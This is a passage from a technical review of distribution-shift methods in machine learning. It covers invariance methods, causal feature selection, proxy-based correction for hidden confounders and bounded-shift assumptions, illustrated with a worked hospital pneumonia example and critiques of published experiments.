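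IRM's deficit is much larger, probably because training failed. On the food stamp, income and unemployment data, its accuracy is the same to two decimal places across five random seeds, as expected if the model always predicts the more common label. The diabetes results fit the same pattern. IRM with a very weak penalty is almost the same as ERM, so a search that included such a penalty and chose settings by accuracy in the training domains should have come close to the MLP. Instead, on income, the tuned IRM models are 15 points behind the MLP in the training domains and 21 points behind in the target domain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a well-trained invariant predictor would have done better.

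Accuracy is also a crude measure on these datasets. If the reconstruction of the diabetes results is right, predicting "no diabetes" for everyone in the target would be 82.6 percent accurate, and the tuned MLP is 83.2 percent accurate.

These results look very different from those on the coloured digits and toy photographs, where the right constraint raised accuracy by 20 points or more. In the digit experiment, the relation between colour and label was reversed in the test images, but nothing suggests that any input in the tabular data reversed its relation to the label. When only P(X) changes and the model can express the true relation, ERM needs no correction, for the reason Shimodaira gave. Reddy and colleagues cite a similar result, that maximum likelihood is then the best possible method in the worst case, though they doubt that real data meet its conditions.

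The choice of model matters too. XGBoost beats the MLP by 3.7 points on the target although both use ERM, while the MLP beats Group DRO by only 1 point. In a later paper on boosting, Reddy and colleagues say that existing methods for new domains often underperform on real tabular data. Before adding their own explanation for boosting's success, they list others that don't involve confounding, such as lower variance, the handling of missing values and the selection of useful inputs.

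Evidence from graph data also casts doubt on whether invariance methods find the features they are designed to find. A molecule can be represented as a graph of atoms and bonds, and some methods try to split it into a "causal" part that determines the label and a "spurious" part that varies between domains. *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the two parts extracted by one such method by using each alone to predict the label and measuring the loss, where lower is better.

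| Data and type of shift | Loss from the "causal" part | Loss from the "spurious" part |
|---|---|---|
| HIV molecules, covariate shift | 0.1035 | 0.1035 |
| HIV molecules, concept shift | 0.2218 | 0.2220 |
| Twitter text, covariate shift | 2.5274 | 2.4446 |

The spurious part predicts the label as well as the causal part, and on Twitter slightly better. Another method, LECI, is meant to give causal edges a weight near 1 and all others a weight near 0. On one set of 4,108 test molecules, it gave all 166,694 edges the same weight, 0.7068, so it failed to distinguish causal edges from the others. LECI was still the most accurate of the causal methods that Xu and colleagues compared.

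They conclude that labels can depend on the part of the graph that varies between domains, and give chemical reasons to expect this. Side groups that earlier work treated as superfluous can determine whether a drug reaches its target. A simpler possible explanation for the equal losses is that the method put causal and spurious pieces into both parts. Either way, the accuracy of these methods isn't evidence that they have found an invariant mechanism.

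### Testing the advice to use only causes

If P(label | its direct causes) is stable, engineers worried about a shift should use only those causes as inputs. Nastl and Hardt tested this advice on 16 tabular datasets in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). They defined three nested sets of inputs, based on what people know about each input's causal relation to the label. The "causal" set contains inputs that have a well-established influence on the label and are unlikely to be influenced by it. The "arguably causal" set adds inputs whose influence is plausible but unconfirmed, or might run in both directions. The full set adds all remaining inputs, including effects of the label.

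According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, models that used all inputs did better than models that used either smaller set when judged on the training and target domains together. They then repeated the comparison on their own eight datasets, without tuning. These are the average accuracies on the target, in percent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
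| MLP | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The conference slides by Reddy and colleagues give the same figures. A third-party summary of their 2026 version lists lower figures for XGBoost (64.4, 72.8 and 72.9), but the pattern is the same.

Almost all of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. With XGBoost, adding them raises accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding the remaining inputs raises it by only 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining inputs lowers accuracy on the target. So the table is strong evidence against using only the causes one is sure of, but weak evidence for including inputs that aren't causes.

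XGBoost's accuracy also fell more between the training domains and the target with the strict set of causal inputs (11.3 points, from 81.2 to 69.9) than with all inputs (8.2 points). Even if P(Y|Z) is stable, the error rate can change because the mix of patients can change, but the advice to use causal inputs would still lead one to hope for a smaller drop.

One reason may be that the strict set leaves out real causes. Suppose vaccination prevents pneumonia, and a cautious analyst includes smoking but omits vaccination. If vaccination rates differ between hospitals, the risk given smoking differs too, even with no confounder. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a strict selection risks omitting relevant causes. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings held up when they checked for misclassified inputs, which is evidence against a few misclassifications being the whole explanation. That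 check can't rule out the effect of a cause that no one recorded.

Reddy and colleagues prefer hidden confounding as the explanation. If poverty affects both smoking and pneumonia, smoking is a cause of pneumonia but not a stable predictor of it, and an address can improve predictions by carrying information about poverty, even though it isn't a cause. This fits the results, but so does the omission of vaccination, and average accuracies aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

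As additional evidence, they score how consistently each term of their information decomposition improves. According to the main text, the score counts how often a term moves in the beneficial direction when accuracy improves. But the formula in the appendix leaves accuracy out and counts how often the term moves that way as the set of inputs grows. A larger set can't contain less information about the label, so conditional informativeness should score highly whether or not the model gets better. V-REx, for instance, scores 0.89 on concept shift, even though its accuracy falls at the last step.

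The datasets may also favor the full set of inputs. Non-causal inputs are most dangerous when they are effects of the label, like the opacity whose meaning changes with the scanner. But Reddy and colleagues count 11 of the 16 datasets in recent benchmark studies as having only inputs that cause the label, and say that in the other five the effects are far fewer than the causes. A benchmark with hardly any effects of the label can't show what happens when their relationship to the label changes. The accuracies in the table also come from untuned models, so tuning could easily erase a half-point difference between two sets of inputs.

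Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that an input can be worth keeping even when it is the one that shifts. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the timing and choice of tests reveal something about how ill a patient is. Modellers often discard this information to make their models easier to transfer, because ordering habits differ between hospitals. The researchers trained models on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays, using laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict later deaths, and applied them to weekend admissions.

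Their network uses the same internal summary of the patient to predict the risk of death, the time until the next test, and which of 21 tests will be missing. They report that ignoring the ordering process made predictions less accurate and made the model transfer less well to weekends. However, staff at one hospital probably keep some of their weekday habits at weekends. At a hospital that gives every patient the same tests at the same hours, the pattern of orders would carry no information, and a model that relied on it could do badly.

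The main defence of causal inputs is that they are meant to limit errors in the worst domain, which average accuracy doesn't measure. In the scanner example, the full model, which used both smoking and opacities, made fewer errors than the stable model until the new scanner's false-positive rate passed 34 percent. A benchmark would therefore favour the full model if that rate were 20 percent and the stable model if it were 40 percent. In the bicycle data of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the full model was better in the average season, but its errors varied three times as much.

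The defence would be more convincing if researchers had observed the worst cases. Nastl and Hardt examined 16 datasets and found none in which using only the causal inputs gave better predictions than using all the inputs. Someone who expects the next shift to resemble those in the benchmarks has good reason to use all the inputs. To test the defence properly, researchers would need to collect many target domains for each dataset, including some in which the relationship between the label and one of its effects changes, and compare the models on the worst of them.

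## Predicting with proxies for the unobserved confounder

Hospital A hasn't recorded which patients are poor, but it has their addresses, and poor people are more likely to live in deprived districts. Address is therefore a proxy, a recorded variable that carries indirect information about an unobserved one, in this case poverty. Let W be 1 for a patient from a deprived district and 0 for anyone else.

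Several methods use a proxy to correct a model for a latent shift, where only P(U) changes between hospitals. P(W|U) must therefore stay fixed, meaning that poor patients are as likely to live in a deprived district at A as at B. The simplest methods also assume that, once we know whether a patient is poor, the address gives no further information about smoking or pneumonia.

### A proxy of known quality

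Suppose a survey has found that 90 percent of poor patients and 20 percent of the others live in deprived districts. At B, 27 percent of all patients do. If π is the share of B's patients who are poor, then

0.27 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π), so π = (0.27 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1.

This is Black Box Shift Estimation with poverty in place of the label and address in place of the classifier's prediction.

The engineers also need the risk of pneumonia in each group, which they can work out from A's records. At A, 76 percent of smokers live in deprived districts, so (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 80 percent of smokers are poor. Of all A's smokers, 78 percent have pneumonia, and 66 percent have pneumonia and live in a deprived district. Let a be the share of smokers who are poor and ill, and b the share who are ill but not poor. Then

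a + b = 0.78

0.9a + 0.2b = 0.66

which gives a = 0.72 and b = 0.06. Dividing by the group sizes gives risks of 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 for poor smokers and 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 for the others. Reweighting the groups to B's 10 percent poverty then gives P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.485, the correct value, although neither hospital recorded poverty.

Simply adding address to the model's inputs doesn't work, because the risk for smokers from the same type of district still differs between A and B. For smokers from deprived districts, the risk is 87 percent at A and 70 percent at B. For other smokers, it is 50 percent at A and 33 percent at B. Address only partly indicates poverty, so the path E → U → Y stays open even when the model uses address.

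The correction also depends on how strongly the proxy is related to poverty. Suppose 50 percent of poor patients and 45 percent of the others live in deprived districts. The calculation then divides by 0.05 instead of 0.7, so an error of 0.01 in B's share of W = 1 becomes an error of 0.2 in q(U=1). The engineers might conclude that 30 percent of B's patients are poor and predict a risk of 68 percent for smokers. Even if they knew P(W|U) exactly, they would need about 1,000 records from B with the strong proxy, and about 250,000 with the weak one, to estimate q(U=1) with a standard error of 0.02.

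If the two percentages were equal, no amount of data would help. In general, the matrix P(W|U), with one column for each hidden group and one row for each value of the proxy, must have rank equal to the number of groups. This rank condition means that no column is a linear combination of the others. A proxy with two values therefore can't separate three groups.

### What the methods add when P(W|U) is unknown

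Usually there is no such survey. Without one, A's records of smoking, address and pneumonia are equally compatible with a hidden variable that matches address exactly. If the hidden variable did match address exactly, 27 percent of B's patients would belong to the high-risk group, and a smoker's risk at B would be 68 percent. But 38 percent of B's patients would also smoke, and only 26 percent do, so data from a second hospital can help to rule out this possibility.

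Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a proxy and a variable that mediates the effect of the inputs on the label. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mediator with labelled data from several domains. Prashant and colleagues need only one discrete proxy, or several source domains that stand in for it. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) try to relax the rank condition on the proxy.

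| Method | Source data | Target data | Main conditions besides latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | One labelled domain, with a proxy and a mediator | Inputs | Discrete U; rank condition; within each hidden group, X affects Y only through the mediator |
| Tsai and colleagues | Several labelled domains, with a proxy | Inputs and proxy | A bridge function exists; completeness |
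| Prashant and colleagues | One labelled domain with a discrete proxy, or one labelled and several unlabelled domains | Inputs | Discrete U; rank condition; some inputs make each hidden group very likely |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Several labelled domains, with an imperfect proxy | Inputs, some proxy values and, in practice, a few labels | Domains mix the groups that the proxy can distinguish in sufficiently different proportions |

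### Adding a mediator

Suppose smoking leads to pneumonia only by damaging the lungs, and A records lung damage. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call such a variable a concept; their example is a physician's summary of a patient's record. Among patients with the same degree of lung damage, smoking, address and pneumonia are related only through poverty, so these three separate signs of the hidden variable are enough to recover it.

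Take the patients with damaged lungs, and suppose half of them are poor. Of the poor patients, 80 percent smoke, 90 percent live in deprived districts and 90 percent have pneumonia. For the others, the figures are 20, 20 and 30 percent. The engineers see only these shares of the patients:

| | All: deprived district | All: other district | Ill: deprived district | Ill: other district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
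| Smokers | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Non-smokers | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Multiply the shares for all patients by some number λ and subtract them from the shares for ill patients. If λ is 0.9, the risk among the poor, the poor patients cancel out. What remains comes from a single group, in which smoking and address are unrelated, so its two rows are proportional. The rows are proportional when

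(0.33 − 0.38λ)(0.105 − 0.33λ) = (0.06 − 0.12λ)(0.105 − 0.17λ),

which simplifies to λ² − 1.2λ + 0.27 = 0. The solutions are 0.9 and 0.3, the risks in the two hidden groups. With more groups, the same calculation becomes an eigendecomposition of a matrix. The engineers don't learn which group is the poor one, but the prediction for B doesn't require it.

The method fails if smoking also raises the risk other than through lung damage, because smoking and pneumonia are then related within each group. The risks must also differ between groups, and the inputs and the proxy must each have at least as many values as there are groups. Only hospital A has to record the proxy and the mediator.

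Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which one hidden group grew from 10 to 90 percent of cases. They measured the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. An ERM model fell from 0.956 on the source to 0.686 on the target. Black Box Shift Estimation left it at 0.679, and weighting for covariate shift lowered it to 0.327. A neural network built around the assumed graph scored 0.813, while one without that structure scored 0.673. Adjusting with the true groups gave 0.917. The proxy in this comparison was noisy, and at the same noise level a direct version of the eigendecomposition for continuous data did worse than ERM. They also report that the network is difficult to tune.

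### Bridge functions

Tsai and colleagues avoid recovering the hidden groups. As Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the method, it looks for a bridge function h(x, w) that satisfies

E[Y | X=x, E=e] = Σ_w h(x, w) P(w | x, e)

in every source domain e, and then applies the same h to the target. For a binary proxy, this means that the risk among smokers is a straight-line function of the share of smokers who live in deprived districts.

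Suppose hospitals A and D both have labels, and 30 percent of patients at D are poor. The engineers draw the line through these two hospitals and read off the risk at any other hospital.

| Hospital | Smokers in deprived districts | Smokers with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A (labelled) | 76% | 78% |
| D (labelled) | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| B (predicted) | 41.5% | 48.5% |
| C (predicted) | 55% | 60% |

The line is 0.129 + 0.857 × share, so h(1, 0) = 0.129 and h(1, 1) = 0.986. These values are further apart than smokers' risks in the two kinds of district, which were 50 and 87 percent at A, because the bridge corrects for errors in using address as a proxy for poverty.

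Both predictions are correct, even for hospital C, where the link between poverty and smoking has changed and the shift isn't a latent one. A method that used only C's inputs would leave a smoker's risk at A's 78 percent. The bridge requires only P(Y|X, U) and P(W|U) to stay fixed, because C's own records show how address is related to smoking. C therefore has to record the proxy.

The same function h can also be used to estimate a causal effect. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of X in a new domain where only the proxy is available. In the smoking example, its formula averages h over the addresses of all patients at B instead of only the smokers' addresses. This gives 0.27 × 0.986 + 0.73 × 0.129 = 0.36, the value of P(Y=1|do(X=1)) at B.

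A bridge that works in any mixture of the hidden groups must give the right risk within each group. For smokers, this requires 0.9h(1, 1) + 0.1h(1, 0) = 0.9 for the poor and 0.2h(1, 1) + 0.8h(1, 0) = 0.3 for the others. With the weak proxy, the solution is h(1, 1) = 6.9 and h(1, 0) = −5.1, and small errors in the proxy's distribution cause large errors in the prediction. With three hidden groups, there would be three equations for the same two unknowns, and usually no solution.

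When U is continuous, completeness replaces the rank condition. One part of it requires that the only function of U that averages to zero for every combination of inputs and domain is zero itself. If a nonzero function also did, adding it to the risk within the hidden groups would leave every source average unchanged, so the engineers could not tell the two sets of risks apart. Another part requires the proxy to carry enough information about U. According to Rahiminasab and colleagues, when the variables are discrete, these conditions mean that the matrices P(U|X, E) and P(W|U) are invertible. Completeness alone doesn't ensure that a bridge exists, so the method needs further conditions.

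### Recovering the groups from a single proxy

Prashant and colleagues do recover the hidden groups, but without a mediator or any proxy values from the target. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns a patient's inputs into a probability for each hidden group. A decoder, which is a single matrix, holds P(W|U). Training adjusts both until they predict the proxy well through P(W|x) = Σ_u P(W|u) P(u|x).
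2. A separate "expert" for each group predicts the label. The model averages the experts' predictions, using the encoder's probabilities as weights. The experts share all their layers except the last, so that small groups don't cause overfitting.
3. At the target, Black Box Shift Estimation uses the inputs to estimate how the size of each group has changed. The model reweights the encoder's probabilities accordingly and leaves the experts alone.

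The method adds groups one at a time until prediction of the proxy on held-out data stops improving. In the version with several source domains, the domain label replaces the proxy, and only one domain needs labels for Y.

The encoder and decoder can fit the proxy in many ways. In the smoking example, they only have to reproduce the shares of smokers (76 percent) and non-smokers (34 percent) who live in deprived districts. The correct solution does this, but so does one in which all smokers and no non-smokers are poor, and the decoder gives poor people a 0.76 probability of living in a deprived district and everyone else a probability of 0.34.

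To limit this freedom, the paper assumes that for every group there are some inputs at which that group has a probability of at least η, where η is above one half. Any two solutions that meet the conditions and fit the data can then differ in P(u|x) by at most a constant times

(1 − η)/(2η − 1).

At η = 0.9 this expression is 0.125. For two groups the constant in the proof is 1, so the probabilities can differ by up to 12.5 percentage points. For three groups the same steps give a bound of 22.5 points. At η = 0.6 the expression is 2, so the bound is uninformative, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Smoking alone gives η = 0.8 and a bound of 33 points.

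Training also includes a penalty on the decoder's most uneven row, meant to select the correct solution when η = 1. With smoking as the only input, the penalty would select a solution in which every smoker belongs to the same group. Reweighting then leaves smokers' predicted risk at B unchanged at 78 percent. Even when η = 1, the penalty may not identify the correct decoder. The paper's main text states that the correct decoder has a strictly lower penalty than any other, but the proof shows only that no other decoder has a lower one. In this example, decoders with 0.76 in one row and anything from 0.24 to 0.34 in the other all have the same penalty.

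Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, provided each new input adds enough information about the hidden group. Smoking status alone is a poor predictor of whether a patient lives in poverty, but fifty survey answers may predict it well. However, inputs that reveal more about the group also reduce the need for a correction. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that if the inputs reveal the group completely, P(Y|X) is the same at source and target, so the best source model is already the best target model. The correction could still help in practice if the group is so rare in training that an ERM model hardly learns about it.

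Another gap is that the theorem concerns P(U|X), while the experts have to learn P(Y|X, U). Suppose the encoder correctly gives A's smokers an 80 percent chance of being poor. Experts that predict 90 percent for poor smokers and 30 percent for the others average to A's 78 percent, but so do experts that predict 75 and 90 percent. At B, the first pair would predict 48.5 percent for smokers and the second 85 percent. The relation between address and pneumonia could show which pair is right, as it did in the calculation with a proxy of known quality, but the paper's training step fits only the average. When there are several sources and only one has labels, there is no such relation to use. The shared layers restrict the experts, and the data would determine the experts' predictions if every patient's group were certain, but then no correction would be necessary.

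### Tests with withheld columns

Prashant and colleagues compared their method with ERM and six other methods on simulated data and on United States census survey records. The figures are percent accuracy on the target.

| Task | Confounder | Proxy | ERM | Best of the other six | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one proxy | Three groups | Simulated | 48.4 | 52.3 | 89.6 |
| Simulated, several sources | Three groups | None | 46.6 | 49.0 | 81.1 |
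| Employment | Disability | Public insurance and independent living | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| Public Coverage | Age | Synthetic, 80% accurate | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| Travel Time | State | Synthetic, 95% accurate | 55.2 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | None, several sources | 80.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Mobility | State | None, several sources | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

The method comes first in every row, but its lead on Mobility is smaller than the 0.8-point standard deviation between runs. Its largest gain on survey data is on Travel Time, where the researchers generated a proxy that identifies the state 95 percent of the time. On Employment, the only task whose proxies are real survey answers, it beats ERM by 3.9 points and the next-best method by 0.7.

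The "unobserved" confounders in the survey data were columns that the researchers withheld from the models. In the three tasks with a proxy, they set the minority group to 5 percent of the training data and 95 percent of the test data, which nearly guarantees an extreme latent shift. For Income and Mobility, they picked Puerto Rico and South Dakota because accuracy there differed most from accuracy in California. The results show that the method can work when its main assumption holds, but not how often that assumption holds. Even in this favourable setup, the Employment proxies may not satisfy the method's assumption that the proxy and the label are related only through disability, because losing a job can directly affect a person's insurance.

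The comparison is an unfair test of ProxyDA, Tsai and colleagues' method. ProxyDA needs both a proxy and several domains, but each task supplied only one of these, so the researchers replaced the missing variable with random noise. They also limited its survey training data to 5,000 records because its memory use grows with sample size. On the other hand, ProxyDA could use test inputs during training, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO received the true confounder. The results are therefore good evidence that the new method can run with less information, but weak evidence that it is better when both a proxy and several domains are available.

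### Proxies that merge hidden groups

Many proxies can't separate all the hidden groups. Suppose some poor patients live in damp housing and others in dry housing, and both groups are equally likely to live in a deprived district. Address can then distinguish poor patients from the rest, but not the two kinds of poor patient. Rahiminasab and colleagues call a set of hidden values with the same proxy distribution a latent equivalence class. This example has three hidden groups but only two classes.

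Their main condition concerns the classes instead of the groups. For each value of the inputs, the class probabilities form a matrix with one row per source domain and one column per class, and its rank must equal the number of classes. Among smokers, 80 percent are poor at hospital A and 63 percent at hospital D. The rows (80, 20) and (63, 37) aren't proportional, so the condition holds. It would fail if both hospitals had the same proportions, or if there were more classes than source domains.

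The paper also requires compatibility, meaning that a single risk for each class must account for the average risk in every source domain. According to the paper, if the conditions hold, the data determine the best predictor for the target domain, even though many bridge functions may fit the source domains.

But the proof leaves out a step, as an example not in the paper shows. Suppose that at A and D, three quarters of poor patients live in damp housing, where smokers have a 95 percent risk, and the rest live in dry housing, where smokers have a 75 percent risk. The average for poor smokers is still 90 percent. With two source hospitals and two classes, compatibility holds automatically, because two equations in two unknowns have a solution. Now consider a hospital H with the same proportion of poor patients as A, all of them in dry housing. Its records of smoking and address have the same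 distribution as A's, so every bridge that fits the sources predicts a risk of 78 percent for its smokers. Their true risk is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 66 percent.

The proof shows that all the fitted bridges agree at the target, but not that they are correct there. For them to be correct, either the risk must be the same throughout each class or the composition of each class must stay fixed. Rahiminasab and colleagues discuss risks that vary within a class, but say that no valid bridge exists in that case. In this example, however, a bridge fits both sources perfectly and fails only at the target.

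The practical method, Proximal Quasi-Bayesian Active Learning (PQAL), is partly protected against this problem because it uses a few target labels. It fits a bridge on the sources, then repeatedly requests proxy values for the cases where its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain. In the experiments, two of every five requested cases also came with a label, and PQAL used the labelled target cases to adjust the bridge. These are the mean squared errors at the largest of five shifts, where lower is better.

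| Data | ERM with a few target labels | ProxyDA | PQAL | Model with the full target pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of rotated shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health records | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census survey records | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

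At the smallest shift, another method that didn't have the full target pool beat PQAL on three of the five datasets. Prashant and colleagues' method, which needs a discrete proxy, had an error of 0.473 in the second row. The confounders, proxies and labels are simulated in all the datasets, but the inputs in the health and census records are real.

The theorem's conditions fail in these experiments, so the experiments don't test it. The discrete proxy records only which quarter of the range of U contains its value, so there are four classes. With two source domains, the matrix can't have rank four. The label, U³X, also varies within classes, since U³ runs from 0.42 to 1 in the top quarter. The low errors are evidence for combining proxies with a few target labels, and the fairest comparison is ERM with a few target labels.

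### How much the engineers can check

Proxy methods arguably replace one untestable assumption with another. Instead of assuming that a causal graph has no hidden confounder, engineers who use these methods assume that a hidden confounder has a certain number of groups and a suitable proxy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concede that their assumptions are typically untestable, because no one observes U. The methods also still depend on a graph, since each rules out certain arrows to or from the proxy.

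Part of the rank condition is testable, however. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues state their version in terms of P(W|E, x), the proxy's distribution in each source domain among cases with the same X, which the engineers can estimate. The paper uses this matrix's condition number to measure how close it is to losing rank, and in its simulations, estimation errors grow with that number. For smokers at A and D, the condition number is about 10 with the strong address proxy and about 120 with the weak one, so the engineers would know not to trust the weak proxy.

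But the rank must be at least the number of hidden groups, and the engineers don't know that number. A binary proxy whose distribution differs clearly between two hospitals gives a matrix of rank 2, which is enough for two groups but not for three. The matrix looks the same in both cases, so the engineers can't use it to tell whether there are two groups or three. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show that without this rank condition, the data generally don't determine the effect.

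A proxy can also reveal shifts that would otherwise go unnoticed. Hospital C's unlabelled records looked just like A's without addresses, but the addresses show that 55 percent of C's smokers live in deprived districts, compared with 76 percent at A. The overall shares of smokers and of patients from deprived districts are the same at both hospitals. A pure latent shift between two hidden groups can't produce that pattern. If C has some labels, the engineers can also check whether C's smokers fall on the line through A and D.

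Address is a questionable proxy when the new hospital is in another city, where the poor may be more or less concentrated. Suppose 30 percent of B's patients who aren't poor live in deprived districts, instead of 20 percent. Then 36 percent of all B's patients do, and the engineers would estimate that 23 percent are poor. If they have also worked out from A's records how often each group smokes, they can use B's smoking rate to make a second estimate, which is 10 percent. Because the estimates differ, the engineers know that something other than poverty has changed, but not whether it is the link between poverty and address or between poverty and smoking.

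So the objection is too strong as a general claim, but it holds for hospital H, where the prediction is wrong by 12 points even though the unlabelled records, including the proxy, match A's exactly.

Tests on real data with a known answer are rare. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues ran one using searches on the travel site Expedia, where some users saw hotels in the site's usual order and others saw them in random order. They used the ordinary searches to estimate how likely users are to click on a hotel placed at the top of the list, with price as a proxy for the hotel's unrecorded qualities. They then compared these estimates with results from the random searches. Over 18 target hotels, the average error was 0.044 with their method and 0.051 with no adjustment for confounding. The gain is small and concerns a causal effect rather than a prediction, but the researchers did not construct the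 confounder themselves.

Labels from the target provide the most direct check on a prediction, if there are enough of them. With 40 labelled smokers from H, the engineers would have less than a 50 percent chance of detecting that the risk isn't 78 percent. They would need about 100 for an 80 percent chance.

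## Weaker assumptions for changes of mixed type

If the engineers suspect that several things differ at hospital B and have no proxy they trust, they can still assume limits on how much changes or on which variables change. A weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but it usually gives a range or a worst case instead of a single answer.

### Letting the risks change by a limited amount

Covariate shift requires patients with the same inputs to have the same risk at both hospitals. A weaker version lets the risk differ by up to some allowance δ:

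|q(Y=1|x) − p(Y=1|x)| ≤ δ for every x.

In the poverty example, 78 percent of A's smokers and 22 percent of its non-smokers have pneumonia, and 26 percent of B's patients smoke. With δ = 0.1, the prevalence at B is between 0.26 × 0.68 + 0.74 × 0.12 = 0.27 and 0.26 × 0.88 + 0.74 × 0.32 = 0.47. The true value, 0.212, is below this range. With δ = 0.3, the non-smokers' risk could fall to 0 and the smokers' risk could rise to 1, so the limits are 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.12 and 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.52 = 0.64.

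| Allowance δ | Prevalence at B | Highest possible error rate of the rule "smokers are ill, others healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (covariate shift) | 0.37 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 to 0.47 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.64 | 52% |

Only the last range contains the truth, but it is too wide for the engineers to tell whether pneumonia is rarer at B than at A, where the prevalence is 0.5, or whether the rule beats a coin toss. Confirming the diagnoses of 100 random patients at B would give the prevalence to within about 8 percentage points.

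The size of the allowance, δ, is an assumption, and B's unlabelled records are compatible with any value of it. The engineers could base δ on the 18-point difference in risk between the labelled hospitals, A and C. Setting δ = 0.18 gives a range of 0.19 to 0.55, which contains the true value. But this is partly luck, because the risk for smokers differs by almost 30 points between A and B. The range contains the true value only because the risk for non-smokers, who are most of B's patients, changed much less.

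Other assumptions limit the change in different ways.

| Assumption | What may change | What stays fixed or limited | What one can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed label shift | P(Y) freely, P(X\|Y) slightly | The distance between the old and new P(X\|Y) | A range for the prevalence |
| Generalized label shift | P(Y), and some aspects of X | P(features\|Y) for some features | Corrected predictions from those features |
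| Sparse joint shift | Y and a few inputs | The other inputs, given Y and those few | The target distribution, under conditions |
| Mixture of known groups | The size of each group | The distribution within each group | The worst average loss |
| Anchor regression | Averages, by limited amounts | Linear relations and noise | The linear model with the lowest worst-case error |
| Random small changes | Everything, slightly | The typical size of the changes | An approximate range |
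| Incomplete graph | Mechanisms with an arrow from E | All other mechanisms | An upper limit on the target error |

*CausalShift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes software that diagnoses the shift and then picks a method. For mixed or uncertain shifts, the software falls back on methods such as weighted conformal prediction, which outputs a range or set of likely labels. According to the preprint, the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction applies under covariate shift, but a mixed shift generally violates that assumption.

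### Relaxed and generalized label shift

The label shift assumption is often slightly wrong even where it seems most natural. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, point out that as the share of positive COVID-19 cases changed, so did treatment, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. They study relaxed label shift, in which P(Y) may change freely while P(X|Y) changes only a little:

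max over y of D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε,

where D is some distance between distributions.

With smoking as the only input, let D be the difference in the share who smoke. At A, 78 percent of ill patients and 22 percent of healthy ones smoke. The highest prevalence at B compatible with the assumption is then

(0.26 − 0.22 + ε) / (0.78 − 0.22).

With ε = 0.05, the range for the prevalence is 0 to 16 percent, which again excludes the true 21.2 percent. The share of smokers among ill patients changed by almost 19 percentage points. Setting ε = 0.19 allows for that change and gives a range of 0 to 41 percent. Each increase of 0.01 in ε raises the upper limit by 1.8 percentage points.

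Garg and colleagues tested existing adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data drawn from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The differences in P(X|Y) came from the datasets, and the researchers created the changes in P(Y) by resampling the target. When P(Y) changed little, popular methods often did better than a model trained only on the source. When it changed severely, all but one of the methods shown for images did worse than that model.

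Two corrections repaired much of the damage:

1. During training, balance the classes in the source data, and balance the target data according to the model's current guesses at the labels.
2. After training, estimate the target's class shares with a label shift method and adjust the predictions accordingly.

The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no label shift. This is good evidence that label shift corrections can help when their assumption is only roughly true. The improvement isn't guaranteed, though, because the estimators in the second step were designed for a fixed P(X|Y), and nobody measured ε. Garg and colleagues say that a small ε is hard to verify from a finite sample. They also found that the rule for stopping training changed accuracy by about 8 points on tabular data,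 so a study that uses target labels to decide when to stop can report a large gain that engineers without those labels wouldn't get.

Generalized label shift, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed in 2020, allows large changes in P(X|Y) as long as some features Φ(X) are unaffected:

q(Φ(x)|y) = p(Φ(x)|y).

If B's new scanner tints every image but leaves the visible signs of pneumonia unchanged, the assumption holds for features that ignore the tint. The engineers can then use those features to estimate the prevalence and adjust the predictions. Such features are hard to find because checking the equation requires target labels. In the poverty example, the only feature computed from smoking status that satisfies the equation is a constant, which gives no information about who is ill. In the RLSbench experiments, two methods based on this assumption improved on the versions without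 it but often did worse than the source-only model when the label shift was severe.

### Sparse joint shift

Sometimes the engineers expect a few inputs to change along with the label. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. If x_I stands for the few inputs that move and x_R for the rest, the assumption is

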